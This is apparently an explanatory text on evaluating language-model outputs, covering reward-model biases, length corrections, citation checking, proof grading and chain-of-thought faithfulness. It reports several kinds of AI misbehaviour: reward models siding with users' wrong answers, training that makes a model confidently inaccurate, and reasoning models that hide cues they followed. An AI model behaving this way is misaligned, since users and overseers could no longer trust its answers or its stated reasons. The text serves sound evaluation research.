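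A bias matters most when it changes which answer wins, so the evaluator should also pair each variant with a wrong answer and check whether the judge still picks the right one. A small bonus for bullet points does little harm if the judge gives a much larger one for the correct year.

### Biases that remain in strong reward models

In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) ran tests of this kind on five reward models. Three were Skywork models, including the one then at the top of the RewardBench2 leaderboard. The other two were a strong model from the Allen Institute for AI (AllenAI) and an older, weaker model based on DeBERTa.

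The length test used school mathematics problems, where an answer can be longer without being any more correct. Each problem had a correct answer, an incorrect one of similar length (171 and 184 words on average) and a wordier version of the correct answer (477 words). A reward model that scored answers only on correctness would rank both correct versions above the incorrect answer equally often. None of the five models did. The DeBERTa model did no better than chance with the ordinary correct answers, but usually picked the correct answer when it was wordy. Several of the newer models were instead more likely to reject a correct answer because it was long. Their developers had curated the training data to remove the preference for long answers, and seem to have overcorrected.

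Fein and colleagues also tested hedging by starting some answers with "I'm not entirely sure, but I think the answer is" and others with "The answer is". When both answers were wrong, every reward model preferred the direct one. When only the correct answer was hedged, their accuracy fell by an average of 22.6%. Training a language model on these scores rewards it for sounding sure, including when it is wrong.

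They also added "confidence: low", "medium" or "high" to the correct answers and recorded which label each reward model scored highest. Ideally, a reward model would give its top score to "high" on questions it answers correctly and to "low" on questions it gets wrong. The second column below gives the correlation between the top-scoring label and whether the reward model answered correctly. The other two columns come from a test in which the user suggests an answer, restricted to questions that the reward model got right without a suggestion.

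| Reward model | Confidence matches correctness | Agrees with a wrong suggestion | Agrees with a right suggestion |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Skywork, Llama 8B | 0.35 | 31% | 89% |
| Skywork, Qwen 8B | 0.18 | 24% | 96% |
| Skywork, Qwen 0.6B | 0.07 | 43% | 84% |
| AllenAI, Llama 8B | 0.27 | 58% | nearly 100% |
| DeBERTa | 0.00 | 63% | 60% |

So the AllenAI model, which could answer all of these questions on its own, preferred the user's wrong answer more than half the time.

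Moving the correct option among positions A to D in multiple-choice questions also changed the results, by 2% to 28%. This is the easiest bias to deal with, since an evaluator can rotate the options and average the results.

The evidence on authorship style is weaker. Fein and colleagues measured how typical each of 4,800 responses was of one language model's writing, compared with other models', and correlated this with the reward. The correlations averaged only about 0.1 in size, though for particular language models they reached 0.2 to 0.4 in either direction. The content also varied, so some of the correlation could reflect real differences in quality. A paraphrasing test would be more convincing.

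These are reward models, and a large prompted language model may be a better judge. *Reward Bias Substitution* (Lamparth, Fein and colleagues, 2026) describes an audit by Wang and colleagues that compared the leading Skywork reward model with a frontier language model acting as a judge. Both scored rewrites of the same length. Of 17 features tested, the reward model favored ten that the judge penalized, including triple spaces between words, hallucinated supporting details and an invented quotation from a named official. Adding a quotation from the mayor to Answer C would presumably earn it a good score from the reward model. Because the audit used the judge's scores as its standard, it could not have found a bias that the two share.

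### Removing a direction from the reward model

Fein and colleagues also tried to repair the reward models without retraining them. A reward model turns an answer into a long list of numbers, h, and computes the reward from that list. To find the part that represents length, they averaged h over wordy answers and over concise ones, took the difference and scaled it to length 1. They then removed that direction, p, from every new answer before computing its reward:

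h′ = h − (p · h)p.

For the DeBERTa model, the length correction cut the correlation between reward and length on a separate set of answers from 0.61 to 0.07. Similar corrections reduced the penalty for hedging in all five models and the effect of position in three. Average accuracy on RewardBench2 fell only slightly after the length correction, from 70.1% to 69.3%.

Removing the direction for agreement with the user didn't work. It made the reward models less likely to accept users' wrong suggestions, but it also made them less likely to accept right ones or caused other damage. This is understandable, because agreeing with a user who is right is part of giving a good answer.

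### Length-controlled win rates

Most prompted judges are commercial models whose internals outsiders can't edit, so users have to correct the scores afterwards. Dubois and colleagues do this for response length on AlpacaEval, a benchmark of 805 instructions.

The raw scores were easy to manipulate. Compared with itself, GPT-4 Turbo won 50% of the comparisons by definition. It won 64.3% when told to answer "with as much detail as possible" and 22.9% when told to be concise.

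Their correction asks what the win rate would be if both answers were equally long. It models the chance that the system wins as

P = logistic(θ + φ × tanh(d/s) + ψγ),

where logistic(x) = 1/(1 + e^−x). The first term, θ, is how good the system is compared with the baseline. In the second, d is the difference in length, s is the standard deviation of that difference, and φ is how much the judge's verdict depends on length for this system. The tanh function keeps the result between −1 and 1, so the thousandth extra word counts for much less than the tenth. In the last term, γ is the difficulty of the question for the baseline and ψ is how strongly this affects the comparison.

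The calculation has three steps:

1. Estimate each question's γ from the results of all the systems on the leaderboard.
2. Fit θ, φ and ψ for one system to the judge's verdicts on its answers.
3. Set the length term to zero, recalculate P for every question, and take the average.

Suppose a system has θ = −0.2 and φ = 1, and its answers are always one standard deviation longer than the baseline's, so the length term is tanh(1), or about 0.76. ψγ is 0.5 for the half of the questions that suit the system and −0.5 for the rest.

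| Questions | P with the length term | P without it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Those that suit it | 0.74 | 0.57 |
| Those that don't | 0.52 | 0.33 |
| Average | 0.63 | 0.45 |

The system seemed to be beating the baseline, but at equal length it would lose more often than it won.

On the real benchmark, the correction narrowed GPT-4 Turbo's range from 22.9%–64.3% to 41.9%–51.6%. It also reversed some rankings. Snorkel's Mistral model, which generated 16 answers and kept the one a reward model scored highest, fell from 34.9% to 30.0%. Claude 3 Opus, whose answers were about half as long, rose from 29.0% to 40.4%. The correlation with Chatbot Arena increased from 0.94 to 0.98, although with only 38 systems the increase was not quite significant (p = 0.07).

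People can raise a judge's score without improving the content, and a correction can give them a new way to do so. Dubois and colleagues cut most of a GPT-4 system's answers to a few characters but kept those that did especially well. The system's raw win rate was 3.7%, but the regression attributed its losses to short answers and raised the rate to 25.9%. Penalizing large values of φ lowered it to 12.2%, still more than three times the raw rate.

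### Style terms in Chatbot Arena

Chatbot Arena has votes from people instead of a judge, and corrects them with a similar regression. Its ratings come from the Bradley-Terry model, the same formula that reward models use to turn two scores into a chance of winning. Style control adds terms for the differences between the two answers:

P(X beats Y) = logistic(θ_X − θ_Y + γ₁z₁ + γ₂z₂ + …).

Here θ_X and θ_Y are the strengths of the two systems. Each z is the difference between the two systems' answers in one feature, such as length or the number of headings, lists or bold phrases. Each γ is that feature's effect on voters (on AlpacaEval, γ related to the difficulty of a question instead). The regression estimates the strengths and effects together, and the corrected ranking uses only the strengths.

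Suppose X and Y meet 1,000 times, and length is the only feature. X's answer is longer in 800 of these contests, and X wins 60% of them. Y's answer is longer in the other 200, and X wins 40% of those. Let z be 1 when X's answer is longer and −1 when Y's is.

1. A 60% chance means that θ_X − θ_Y + γ = ln(0.6/0.4), or 0.405.
2. A 40% chance means that θ_X − θ_Y − γ = −0.405.
3. Adding the two equations gives θ_X − θ_Y = 0, and so γ = 0.405.

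X won 560 of 1,000 contests, a lead of about 42 points on the leaderboard's Elo scale, which comes from chess. After the correction, the two systems are equal.

Votes between two systems, X and Y, can separate X's strength from the length of its answers only if Y's answer was sometimes longer. Chatbot Arena avoids this limit by using the same length coefficient, γ, for every system, so that γ can be estimated from other contests. This assumes that voters reward length equally whichever system wrote the answer. AlpacaEval estimates a separate length coefficient, φ, for each system, so it has to rely on variation in that system's own answers. Both methods also assume that a given difference in style adds the same amount on the logistic scale for every task, so that two hundred extra words help a recipe as much as a proof.

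### When length carries information

A more serious assumption is that the extra length has no value of its own. Suppose the extra length in X's longer answers came from quoting the council minutes, and voters liked that. The 1,000 votes would be the same, so the regression would still give γ = 0.405 and would remove credit that X had earned.

An experiment can settle this, though no regression on the votes can. The evaluator can pad some answers with words that add nothing and measure how often the padded version beats the original. If it wins 60% of the time, the whole correction was justified. If it wins only 52%, then γ for empty length is about 0.08, and using this figure in the regression would leave X with a win rate of about 55% at equal length. The remaining advantage comes from something that longer answers contain. That may still be something worthless, such as an invented book,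 so the evaluator also has to check the content.

Even after correcting for length, GPT-4 Turbo's concise answers scored 41.9%, eight points below its ordinary ones. Either the correction missed some of the length bias or the concise answers left out things that people wanted. Dubois and colleagues acknowledge that their method suits someone who wants to compare answers as if they were equally long. Someone choosing a system will get its answers at their actual length, so it makes sense to publish both the corrected and uncorrected scores.

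### Penalising length during training

Correcting the reward used in training changes a model's answers, not just its ranking on a leaderboard. Lamparth and colleagues tested what happens when a developer tries to stop a model from becoming long-winded.

They trained Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, a language model with 3 billion parameters, using the leading Skywork reward model. For each prompt, the model wrote four answers, and training made those that scored above the group's average more likely. They penalized length by subtracting λ points from the score for every 100 tokens in the answer, and did four runs of 600 steps at each of λ = 0, 4 and 8.

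| Measure | Before training | λ = 0 | λ = 4 | λ = 8 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Average length in tokens | 192 | 204 | 188 | 170 |
| Accuracy on MMLU | 0.60 | 0.61 | 0.61 | 0.62 |
| Accuracy on TriviaQA | 0.56 | 0.56 | 0.52 | 0.41 |
| Average stated confidence | 0.81 | 0.80 | 0.82 | 0.84 |
| How well confidence separates right from wrong (0.5 is chance) | 0.71 | 0.72 | 0.71 | 0.65 |

MMLU is a multiple-choice exam covering many subjects, and TriviaQA asks factual questions that the model answers in its own words. Stated confidence is the probability the model gave for its TriviaQA answers.

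The penalty shortened the answers, as intended, and MMLU scores stayed the same. But under the larger penalty, the model got 41% of the TriviaQA questions right instead of 56%, and was slightly more confident in its answers. A developer who checked only answer length and MMLU scores would have missed both changes.

Lamparth and colleagues call this reward bias substitution. Training still favors high-scoring answers after one feature is removed from the reward, so it reinforces another feature that the reward model scores highly. They explain the confidence by noting that hedges add length. "I'm not entirely sure, but I think" is about ten tokens, which lowers the score by 0.8 points when λ is 8, and the reward model probably already gave such hedges low scores.

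This seems plausible, but it doesn't explain the whole result. The gap between average confidence and accuracy grew from 0.24 to 0.43, with 0.15 of that increase coming from the fall in accuracy and 0.04 from the rise in confidence. Leaving out hedges makes wrong answers sound surer, but it doesn't lower accuracy. Runs without the penalty stayed at their starting level, which establishes that the penalty caused the damage. The experiment doesn't show that the model became less accurate because it was learning to sound more confident.

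The size of the penalty matters too. Without one, training lengthened the answers by only about 12 tokens, so there was little to correct. The penalty of 4 more than reversed this increase, and its effects on accuracy and confidence were too small to be sure of. Clear damage appeared only at 8, which made the answers shorter than before training. The result may therefore apply better to excessive corrections than to moderate ones.

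The experiment also used only one small model and one reward model. The confidence interval for the fall to 41% runs from 29% to 52%, far wider than 1,000 questions alone would produce, so the four runs must have differed a great deal. Answers were limited to 256 tokens, and shortening a 200-token answer may do more harm than shortening a 2,000-token one. The researchers also measured sycophancy and found no clear change.

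Some evidence from larger models is more reassuring. In *From Constitutions to Control*, Gaebler, Isley and colleagues (2026) changed the weights of individual criteria in a reward for models with 12 to 20 billion parameters, and the targeted behaviours changed largely independently of one another. However, they used the reward to choose answers for the model to imitate and did not run reinforcement learning against it. The experiment with the length penalty shows that substitution can happen in an ordinary training setup, but not how often it happens in the much larger systems people use.

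### Why a fixed test set can't detect the move

After correcting a reward model, developers usually test it on a fixed set of answers. Lamparth and colleagues prove that such a test can't always distinguish a bias that has gone from one that has moved. They classify the possible outcomes by what happens to the trained model's answers:

| True quality | Other irrelevant features stay the same | Another irrelevant feature changes |
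| --- | --- | --- |
| Rises | The correction worked | It worked, with a side effect |
| Stays the same | It did nothing useful | Substitution |
| Falls | Overcorrection | Harmful substitution |

The proof uses a simple reward that adds up length, confidence and quality, though only quality matters. The correction removes length. On the test set the three features are unrelated, so the corrected reward no longer depends on length, and the correction appears to work.

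But the features may be correlated in the answers of the language model that training starts from. If its short answers tend to be its confident ones, a reward that stops favouring length will also let confidence rise. The table shows four starting models that differ only in these correlations. It follows their proof, with the sign for confidence reversed to match this example and the penalty for moving away from the starting model set at 1. In every row, length falls by one standard deviation.

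| Correlation of length with confidence | Correlation of length with quality | Change in confidence | Change in quality | Outcome |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | −0.5 | 0 | +0.5 | The correction worked |
| −0.5 | −0.5 | +0.5 | +0.5 | It worked, with a side effect |
| −0.5 | 0.1 | +0.5 | −0.1 | Harmful substitution |
| 0 | 0.5 | 0 | −0.5 | Overcorrection |

Each change is the correlation with its sign reversed. All four rows have the same reward, correction and test answers, so they also have the same scores on the test set. More test answers of the same kind wouldn't help, nor would knowing the true quality of each one, because the missing information is about the answers the trained model will write.

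The proof shows that a fixed test can fail completely, but not that it usually does. In an experiment that Lamparth and colleagues cite, ten reward models' accuracy on a standard benchmark correlated at 0.75 with their performance in best-of-n selection and at 0.61 with their performance in reinforcement learning. Correlations this strong make the benchmark useful to developers, but not sufficient on its own.

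Their definition of substitution is also rather broad, since it counts any change in another irrelevant feature, even a decrease. If a length penalty also made a model less boastful without changing quality, that would count as neutral substitution, though few people would object to it.

There is evidence that real features are related in this way. Lamparth and colleagues examined 14,375 responses by eight language models to Reddit posts in which other users had judged the poster to be in the wrong. Responses that took the poster's side were about 125 characters shorter than the rest, after controlling for the model and the post. A penalty on length might therefore encourage a model to agree with people.

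### Thirty published corrections

Lamparth and colleagues then reviewed 30 published works on correcting biases in this kind of training. In five of them, true quality fell in at least one setting. Another 12 tested answers produced under optimisation and reported an improvement, but did not report what happened to the other features. The remaining 13 did not measure the quality of such answers. None of the 30 measured the confidence of these answers, though a length penalty is likely to affect it.

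The corrections may have worked, but nobody can tell from the published results which of them removed a bias and which moved it elsewhere.

Two of the five failures emerged only when Lamparth and colleagues repeated the tests. One involved a method by Huang and colleagues that fits a smooth curve to the rewards as a function of length and subtracts it. On prompts from AlpacaEval, this reduced the average size of the correlation between reward and length from 0.32 to 0.04 when all the answers were pooled. But best-of-n selection compares answers to the same question. Within each question, all four newer reward models now preferred shorter answers, and for three of them the correlation was larger than before the correction. With one reward model, accuracy on school mathematics fell by 3.6 points.

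The other was Fein and colleagues' method, which removes a direction from the reward model. It still improved the chosen answers with four of the five reward models. The two papers share three authors, who deserve some credit for reporting a failure of their own method.

### Testing a correction

Lamparth and colleagues mainly advise testing the answers that a correction leads to. A developer can do this without a full training run, by using best-of-n selection or a short run of reinforcement learning, once with the original reward and once with the corrected one. They recommend repeating the test from at least two language models with different origins, since the correlations that decide the outcome come from the starting model.

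For each set of answers, the developer should report correctness and at least the length, the stated confidence and the rate of agreement with users' mistakes. The correctness test should resemble the way people will use the model. In the experiment with the length penalty, open questions showed a drop in correctness that didn't appear with multiple-choice questions. The judge of the final answers should also be independent of the reward model, or it may make the same mistakes.

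They also ask developers to report the spread of the rewards before and after the correction. Halving every reward leaves the ranking of answers unchanged, but in training it has the same effect as doubling the penalty for moving away from the starting model. A correction that shrinks the rewards can therefore seem to improve a model's behavior only because the model was trained less.

A developer needs about 2,400 test questions for each version to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in accuracy from 56% to 52%, or somewhat fewer if both versions answer the same questions. The developer also needs several training runs, because adding questions doesn't measure how much runs differ.

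Even then, the result covers only the features measured. If length, confidence and agreement don't change, the same pressure may instead be producing headings or invented quotations. Scoring answers for correctness will catch some of this, but if an answer about a small town's bridge gives the right year and a false reason, the score won't reveal that the reason is false.

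## Checking whether sources and reasoning support the answer

An answer can give the correct year but cite a book that doesn't exist, so an evaluator has to check the stated reasons too. The evaluator checks the sources first, because a nonexistent book is quicker to discover than a faulty argument, and then checks the steps from the sources to the conclusion. Finding out whether the stated reasons produced the answer requires an experiment on the model.

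### From an answer to single claims

Checking the sources takes four steps:

1. Split the answer into claims that could be true or false separately. "The bridge cost £40,000 and took two years to build" is two claims.
2. Reword each claim so that it makes sense on its own. "It opened in 1931" has to name the bridge, or a checker might accept minutes about a different one.
3. Open the cited source and find the passage. If there is no such source, record that and move on.
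4. Decide whether the passage supports the claim as worded: fully, partly or not at all.

The local history in answer B fails at step 3. A real history of the town that never mentions the bridge would fail at step 4. Small differences in wording also matter. If the 1930 minutes record that the council expected to open the bridge the next year, they support a claim about the council's plans but don't show whether the bridge opened on time.

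Long answers often contain more claims than anyone has time to check. If 4 claims out of 40 lack support, a random sample of 10 will include none of them about 30% of the time. It is better to check every claim the conclusion depends on and sample only from the rest.

### Citation precision and recall

Two figures summarise the results. Citation recall is the share of an answer's statements that their citations fully support. Citation precision is the share of its citations that support the statement they are attached to. Here is an invented answer of four sentences, with what a checker found:

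| Sentence | Cited source | What the checker found |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The bridge opened in 1931. | Council minutes | Full support |
| It cost £40,000 and took two years to build. | Council accounts | Supports the cost only |
| | Engineer's report | Supports the building time only |
| It replaced a ferry that had run since 1840. | Town guide | Supports the ferry, but not the date |
| | Local history | No such book |
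| The mayor opened it before a large crowd. | None | No support |

The first two sentences have full support, so recall is 2/4, or 50%. The usual rule for precision comes from *Evaluating Verifiability in Generative Search Engines* (Liu, Zhang and Liang, 2023). A citation that partially supports a sentence counts only if that sentence's citations together support it fully and none does so alone. The accounts and the engineer's report therefore count, but the town guide doesn't. Three of the five citations count, so precision is 60%.

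An evaluator needs both figures. A system that cited every page on the internet after each sentence would have high recall and terrible precision, while one that cited a single sentence correctly and left nine without citations would have a precision of 100% and a recall of 10%. Liu and colleagues also combine the two in an F₁ score,

F₁ = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall),

which is about 0.55 here.

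The figures depend on how finely the checker divides the answer. Liu and colleagues score whole sentences. The same answer contains seven single claims, four of which have support: the year, the cost, the building time and the ferry. If the checker scores these claims separately and matches each citation to the claim it was meant for, recall rises to 57% and precision to 80%. Scores from two audits are therefore comparable only if both used the same unit.

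### Generative search in 2023

Generative search engines answer questions in prose and cite web pages. In February and March 2023, Liu and colleagues asked four of these systems 1,450 questions each. The questions included old Google searches, new posts from a Reddit forum and essay questions from the entrance exam for All Souls College, Oxford. Thirty-four trained online workers rated the answers and then opened the cited pages.

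| System | Fluency (1 to 5) | Perceived usefulness (1 to 5) | Citation recall | Citation precision |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Bing Chat | 4.40 | 4.34 | 58.7% | 89.5% |
| NeevaAI | 4.43 | 4.48 | 67.6% | 72.0% |
| Perplexity | 4.51 | 4.56 | 68.7% | 72.7% |
| YouChat | 4.59 | 4.62 | 11.1% | 63.6% |

On average, citations fully supported only 51.5% of the sentences, and 74.5% of the citations supported the sentence they were attached to. YouChat scored lowest on both citation measures but highest on both of people's ratings of the answers.

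Liu and colleagues report a correlation of −0.96 between perceived usefulness and citation precision, which can be reproduced from the four rows of the table. If the two qualities were unrelated, four points would still give a correlation at least this strong about one time in twenty, and the usefulness scores differ by only 0.28 points. The correlation is also across products, so it doesn't establish that the answers people liked within one product had worse citations, though Liu and colleagues come close to claiming this in their introduction.

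They attribute the negative correlation to some systems copying text from the pages they cited. A source nearly always supports text copied from it, but that text may not answer the question. When asked whether cooperation or competition drives the evolution of society, Bing Chat copied statements about biological evolution. Its citations were accurate, but the answer was of little use. Raters were right to mark it down, so part of the correlation reflects good judgment.

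### Later audits

These products have since changed a lot or disappeared, and companies now also sell research assistants, often called "deep research", which run many searches and write a long report. The newer audits use different questions and definitions, so their percentages don't form a trend.

*DeepTRACE* (2025) found citation accuracy of 40% to 80% across search engines and research assistants. Research assistants could cite thoroughly and were less overconfident, but the sources they listed still did not support a large share of their statements. Their answers to questions of public debate were highly one-sided.

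Results on other benchmarks also vary widely. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (2026) cites two. On a set of 100 doctoral-level tasks, citation accuracy ranged from 78% for OpenAI's research assistant to 94% for Claude with search. On the other benchmark, drawn from real requests to Perplexity, the best system scored only 65% for citation quality and 68% for factual accuracy. The paper, which studies citations to web addresses that don't exist, also criticizes such benchmarks for testing whether a source supports a claim but not whether the cited address exists.

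*Cited but Not Verified* (2026) scores three things separately: whether the link works, whether the page is on the right topic, and whether the facts match. When research assistants searched more deeply, factual accuracy fell consistently while the link and topic scores stayed stable, so a developer who tested only those two would have missed the problem. The paper attributes the fall to information overload. Whatever the cause, a longer list of references is poor evidence of careful research.

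### Scoring the claims, and what the score misses

An evaluator can also check claims against the best available sources, whether or not the answer cites them. Sewon Min and colleagues (2023) introduced FActScore, a well-known method for doing this. They split model-written biographies into atomic facts, short statements that each contain one piece of information, and calculated the share that Wikipedia supported. ChatGPT scored 58% at the time.

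Scoring an answer by the share of its claims that are true is much more informative than giving it one overall mark for accuracy, but it counts every claim equally. Suppose an answer makes eight claims, two of them false, and so scores 75%. If the model adds twelve true but trivial claims (the bridge crosses water, the town has a council), the score rises to 90%, though the same two claims are still false. Evaluators should therefore report the number of false claims as well as the score, and score the important claims separately.

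The score also does not account for omissions. In *How Well Do Large Language Models Truly Ground?*, Lee, Joo and colleagues (2023) give the example of a hiring team that asks a model about a candidate's résumé. An answer that leaves out a key qualification can be entirely accurate and still lead the team to reject the candidate. They therefore also measure how many of the source's essential facts the answer includes. They also call this recall, but it differs from citation recall, which covers only what the answer says.

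Suppose an engineer's report on the bridge contains five essential facts: it opened in 1931, it carries the main road, an engineer inspected it last year, the inspection found corrosion, and lorries may no longer cross. An answer that gives only the first three has a precision of 100%, a recall of 60% and an F₁ of 0.75. That score is fairly high, yet a driver who relied on the answer could take a lorry onto the bridge. Somebody has to decide which facts are essential to the question, and in this case the grade should probably depend only on the last two.

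Lee and colleagues also edited some documents to contradict well-known facts, which shows whether a model is using the document or its training. They tested 25 models, all now old. On unaltered documents, the best model, a version of GPT-3.5, scored 65.7 out of 100 when given only the relevant documents and 56.9 when given similar but irrelevant ones as well. The researchers found that a model could often give the right answer and still leave out facts or add others from its training.

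Misleading selection is harder to score than simple omission because the missing material may be in a document the answer doesn't cite. A checker can catch some cases by reading the paragraphs around each cited passage. To catch the rest, the checker has to search for evidence against the conclusion, which few scoring systems require.

A bad source can also fully support a claim. If a travel website says the bridge opened in 1929, an answer that cites it for that year has perfect citation precision. Before accepting the year, a checker should ask how the website's author could have known it, and whether other sites that agree took it from the same source. The source's interests also matter. The bridge's builder, for example, is a weaker authority on its safety than an independent inspector. *Claim-Gated Source-Risk Auditing for Generative Search* (2026) proposes auditing whether an answer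 preserves a "material relationship" as well as whether the citation supports the answer's words. The paper tests only whether its software applies the rules correctly, and leaves tests against human judgment for later.

### Does each step follow?

Good sources can still lead to a bad argument. Suppose the minutes show that the council approved the bridge in 1929, and an answer gives 1931 as the opening year because such bridges usually took two years to build. The premises and the conclusion may all be true, but the premises make 1931 only somewhat likely, because the work could have started late. A useful test is to assume every premise is true and look for a way the conclusion could still be false.

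In mathematics no such possibility may remain, and a single invalid step is enough to break a proof. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, give a neat example. The theorem is that

p(x) = x³ − x² − x + 1

is never negative when x is at least −1. A faulty proof says that p(x) = (x − 1)(x + 1)², and that both factors are nonnegative. The theorem is true, but the factorisation is wrong, which we can see by trying x = 0: p(0) is 1, while the product is −1. The second factor is fine, but x − 1 is negative for every x below 1. The correct factorisation is (x − 1)²(x + 1), and both of *its* factors are nonnegative where they need to be.

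A grader who knows only that the theorem is true might pass this proof. To avoid that, the grader should write down what each line depends on, test the line on an easy case, and mark the first line that doesn't follow. This matters more for longer proofs. If each of 20 steps has an independent 98% chance of being valid, the chance that all 20 are valid is about 67%.

### Experts grading proofs

In March 2025, Petrov, Dekoninck and colleagues tested models for *Proof or Bluff?* on the six problems of that year's USA Mathematical Olympiad, within hours of their release, and had experts grade the proofs. Models had already done well in contests that mark only a final number. On these proofs, Gemini 2.5 Pro earned about 25% of the points and every other model earned less than 5%. The *Open Proof Corpus*, a collection of more than 5,000 model proofs that people graded later that year, also showed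 a gap between reaching the right final answer and proving it.

These scores went out of date quickly. In July 2025, systems from OpenAI and Google DeepMind each solved five of the six problems at the International Mathematical Olympiad, with written proofs that earned 35 points out of 42, enough for a gold medal. By February 2026, OpenAI was attempting First Proof, a set of ten research-level problems in specialised fields. OpenAI's *Our First Proof submissions* (2026) notes that correctness on such problems is hard to establish without expert review.

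An olympiad problem has a known solution and a marking scheme, and a trained grader can mark an answer in an afternoon. Only a handful of people may be able to judge the proof of a new result in a narrow field, and they may need months. Models' ability to write proofs has improved much faster than the number of graders has grown.

### The 722 manuscripts

On 6 October 2026, OpenAI announced in *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* that it was releasing 722 manuscripts on 372 problems from an unreleased internal model. According to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model*, they came from an evaluation in which OpenAI gave the model about 4,000 problems, and most took the equivalent of about three hours of computing on ChatGPT Pro. OpenAI warned that results without a machine-checked proof could contain errors.

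A day after releasing 722 manuscripts, OpenAI withdrew three of them because of a sign error. Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) reports that the error invalidated an argument in one paper and a construction that two others depended on. OpenAI also revised 14 more manuscripts. Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026) point out in *On mass-produced math* that repairs are normal in frontier mathematics.

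Accounts differ on how much of the collection a machine had checked. Leech and colleagues report that 42% had a complete machine-checked proof. The mathematician Melissa Lee writes in *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (Information Age, 2026) that OpenAI claims to have formalised 300 of the main results. The two figures agree if they refer to the 722 manuscripts, since 300 is about 42% of 722, but 300 would be 81% of the 372 problems. Either way, a large part of the release had no such check.

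Seventeen of the 722 manuscripts (2.4%) were withdrawn or revised, but this isn't an error rate, because it counts only the faults found in the first few days. The papers are hard to read, which weakens the argument that more errors would have surfaced if there were many, given how many mathematicians would love to catch OpenAI in a mistake. A colleague of Lee's tried to read one about a favourite problem and found it so unintelligible that, as a journal editor, he would have thrown it away. The MIT mathematician Andrew Sutherland, quoted in Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026), expects most of the results to prove correct or fixable but some proofs to contain errors, possibly serious ones.

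Sutherland also wants OpenAI to publish the problems the model failed to solve. These matter because screening with a low false positive rate can still let through many errors when most attempts fail. Suppose, as an invented example, that the model found correct proofs for 335 of 4,000 problems and wrote flawed proofs for the other 3,665. If the company's screening passed every correct proof and only 1% of the flawed ones, it would release about 372 results, and about 37 of them, or one in ten, would be wrong.

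A random sample would give a much better estimate than waiting for complaints. If experts fully checked 30 randomly chosen manuscripts and found no errors, we could be 95% confident that fewer than about one in ten contained an error they would have caught. Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026) reports that the number theorist Kevin Buzzard looked through 30 manuscripts in his field. Seven seemed notable to him, and only one was formally verified. But he chose them by subject, and a review like this is far quicker than fully checking each proof.

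OpenAI has released even less about one later result. According to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up*, the company claimed on 26 October to have proved that Yang–Mills theory, which underlies modern particle physics, has a sound mathematical basis. It kept the 1,147-page proof private while a committee of physicists decided what to do with it. Until others can read the proof, they can judge the claim only by the company's record.

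### What a Lean check certifies

Lean is a programming language in which people or models can write mathematical statements and proofs. A small program called the kernel checks that every step follows from the definitions, the axioms and earlier results. A proof that passes this check proves the formal statement, unless it adds its own axioms or uses Lean's "sorry" keyword, which lets an unfinished proof through.

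Formal proof checking is the strongest check available for support, but it applies only to the formal statement, which may differ from the theorem someone had in mind. In Lean, for example, subtraction on the natural numbers never goes below zero, so 3 − 5 is defined as 0. A model could prove in one line that a − b is never negative for natural numbers a and b, and Lean would correctly accept the proof. A reader who took this as a fact about ordinary subtraction would be wrong. A statement's assumptions can also contradict each other, in which case any conclusion follows from them.

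People therefore have to read the formal statement and every definition it uses. It helps if someone who hasn't seen the original translates the statement back into ordinary language, and if someone confirms that at least one real case satisfies the assumptions. This review is usually far less work than checking the whole proof, but the reviewer must know both Lean and the subject. When Leech and colleagues wrote, four days after the October release, nobody had confirmed that its formal statements matched the original problems.

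Even when the statement is right, a successful check doesn't establish that the accompanying paper is correct. Bastounis and colleagues gave ChatGPT the faulty proof about p(x) and asked for a version in Lean. It returned a correct proof with the right factorisation, which established the theorem but didn't fix the error in the written argument.

They report a similar mismatch in OpenAI's proof about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe fluid flow. The company published it in September 2026 with a formal proof in Lean. One lemma in the paper bounds the size of a function and its first m derivatives using four additional derivatives of another function. The closest result in the Lean code needs five, so it is weaker than the lemma and doesn't prove it. In a second example, both the bound and the argument for it differ between the paper and the Lean code.

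Bastounis and colleagues do not claim that the written proof is wrong. Hansen thinks the Lean code contains a solution to the problem, and OpenAI says its models may have found two distinct proofs. The mismatch hardly matters to someone who only wants to know whether the theorem is true, but a mathematician who builds on the paper's lemma is relying on an argument that no machine has checked.

The paper also proves that translating mathematical prose into Lean with its meaning intact is, in general, harder than any problem a computer can solve, so no program can always get it right. Two experts can still compare one lemma with one piece of code, which is roughly what the paper does. Its claim that a successful check may offer "no confidence" in the written argument goes a little too far. If the written and formal proofs follow the same plan and differ in one exponent, the formal proof is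 decent evidence that the plan works, though it doesn't guarantee every line.

### Did the stated reasons produce the answer?

None of these checks tests faithfulness. A common way to do that is the hint test. The evaluator adds a cue that points to one answer and sees whether the model follows it without saying so:

1. Ask a set of multiple-choice questions and record the answers.
2. Ask them again with a cue, such as "I think the answer is C, but I'd like your view".
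3. Keep the questions on which the model changed its answer to the one in the cue.
4. Count how often the stated reasoning for those answers mentions the cue's influence.

Models sometimes change their answers without a cue, so the count of changed answers needs a correction. Suppose there are 1,000 questions with four options each. With the cue added, 200 answers change to the suggested option and 40 change to one of the other two options. That is about 20 chance changes per option, so the cue probably caused about 180 of the 200. If the reasoning mentions the cue in 60 of the 200 cases, the corrected rate of mention is 60/180, or 33%, rather than 30%.

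Turpin and colleagues introduced this kind of test in *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2023). In one version, the right answer to every worked example in the prompt was option A. In another, the user suggested an answer. Across 13 reasoning tasks, these cues lowered accuracy by as much as 36 percentage points. The researchers read 426 explanations that supported the biased answers, and only one mentioned the bias. The others gave ordinary-looking reasons for the suggested answer.

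The models in that study, GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0, wrote their reasoning only when asked. Reasoning models are trained to work through a problem at length before answering. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, Chen and colleagues at Anthropic (2025) used six kinds of hint to test whether this working shows what influenced the answer. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hints it used 25% of the time on average, and DeepSeek R1 39%. Explanations that left out a hint the model had used tended to be longer than those that mentioned it, so brevity doesn't explain the omissions.

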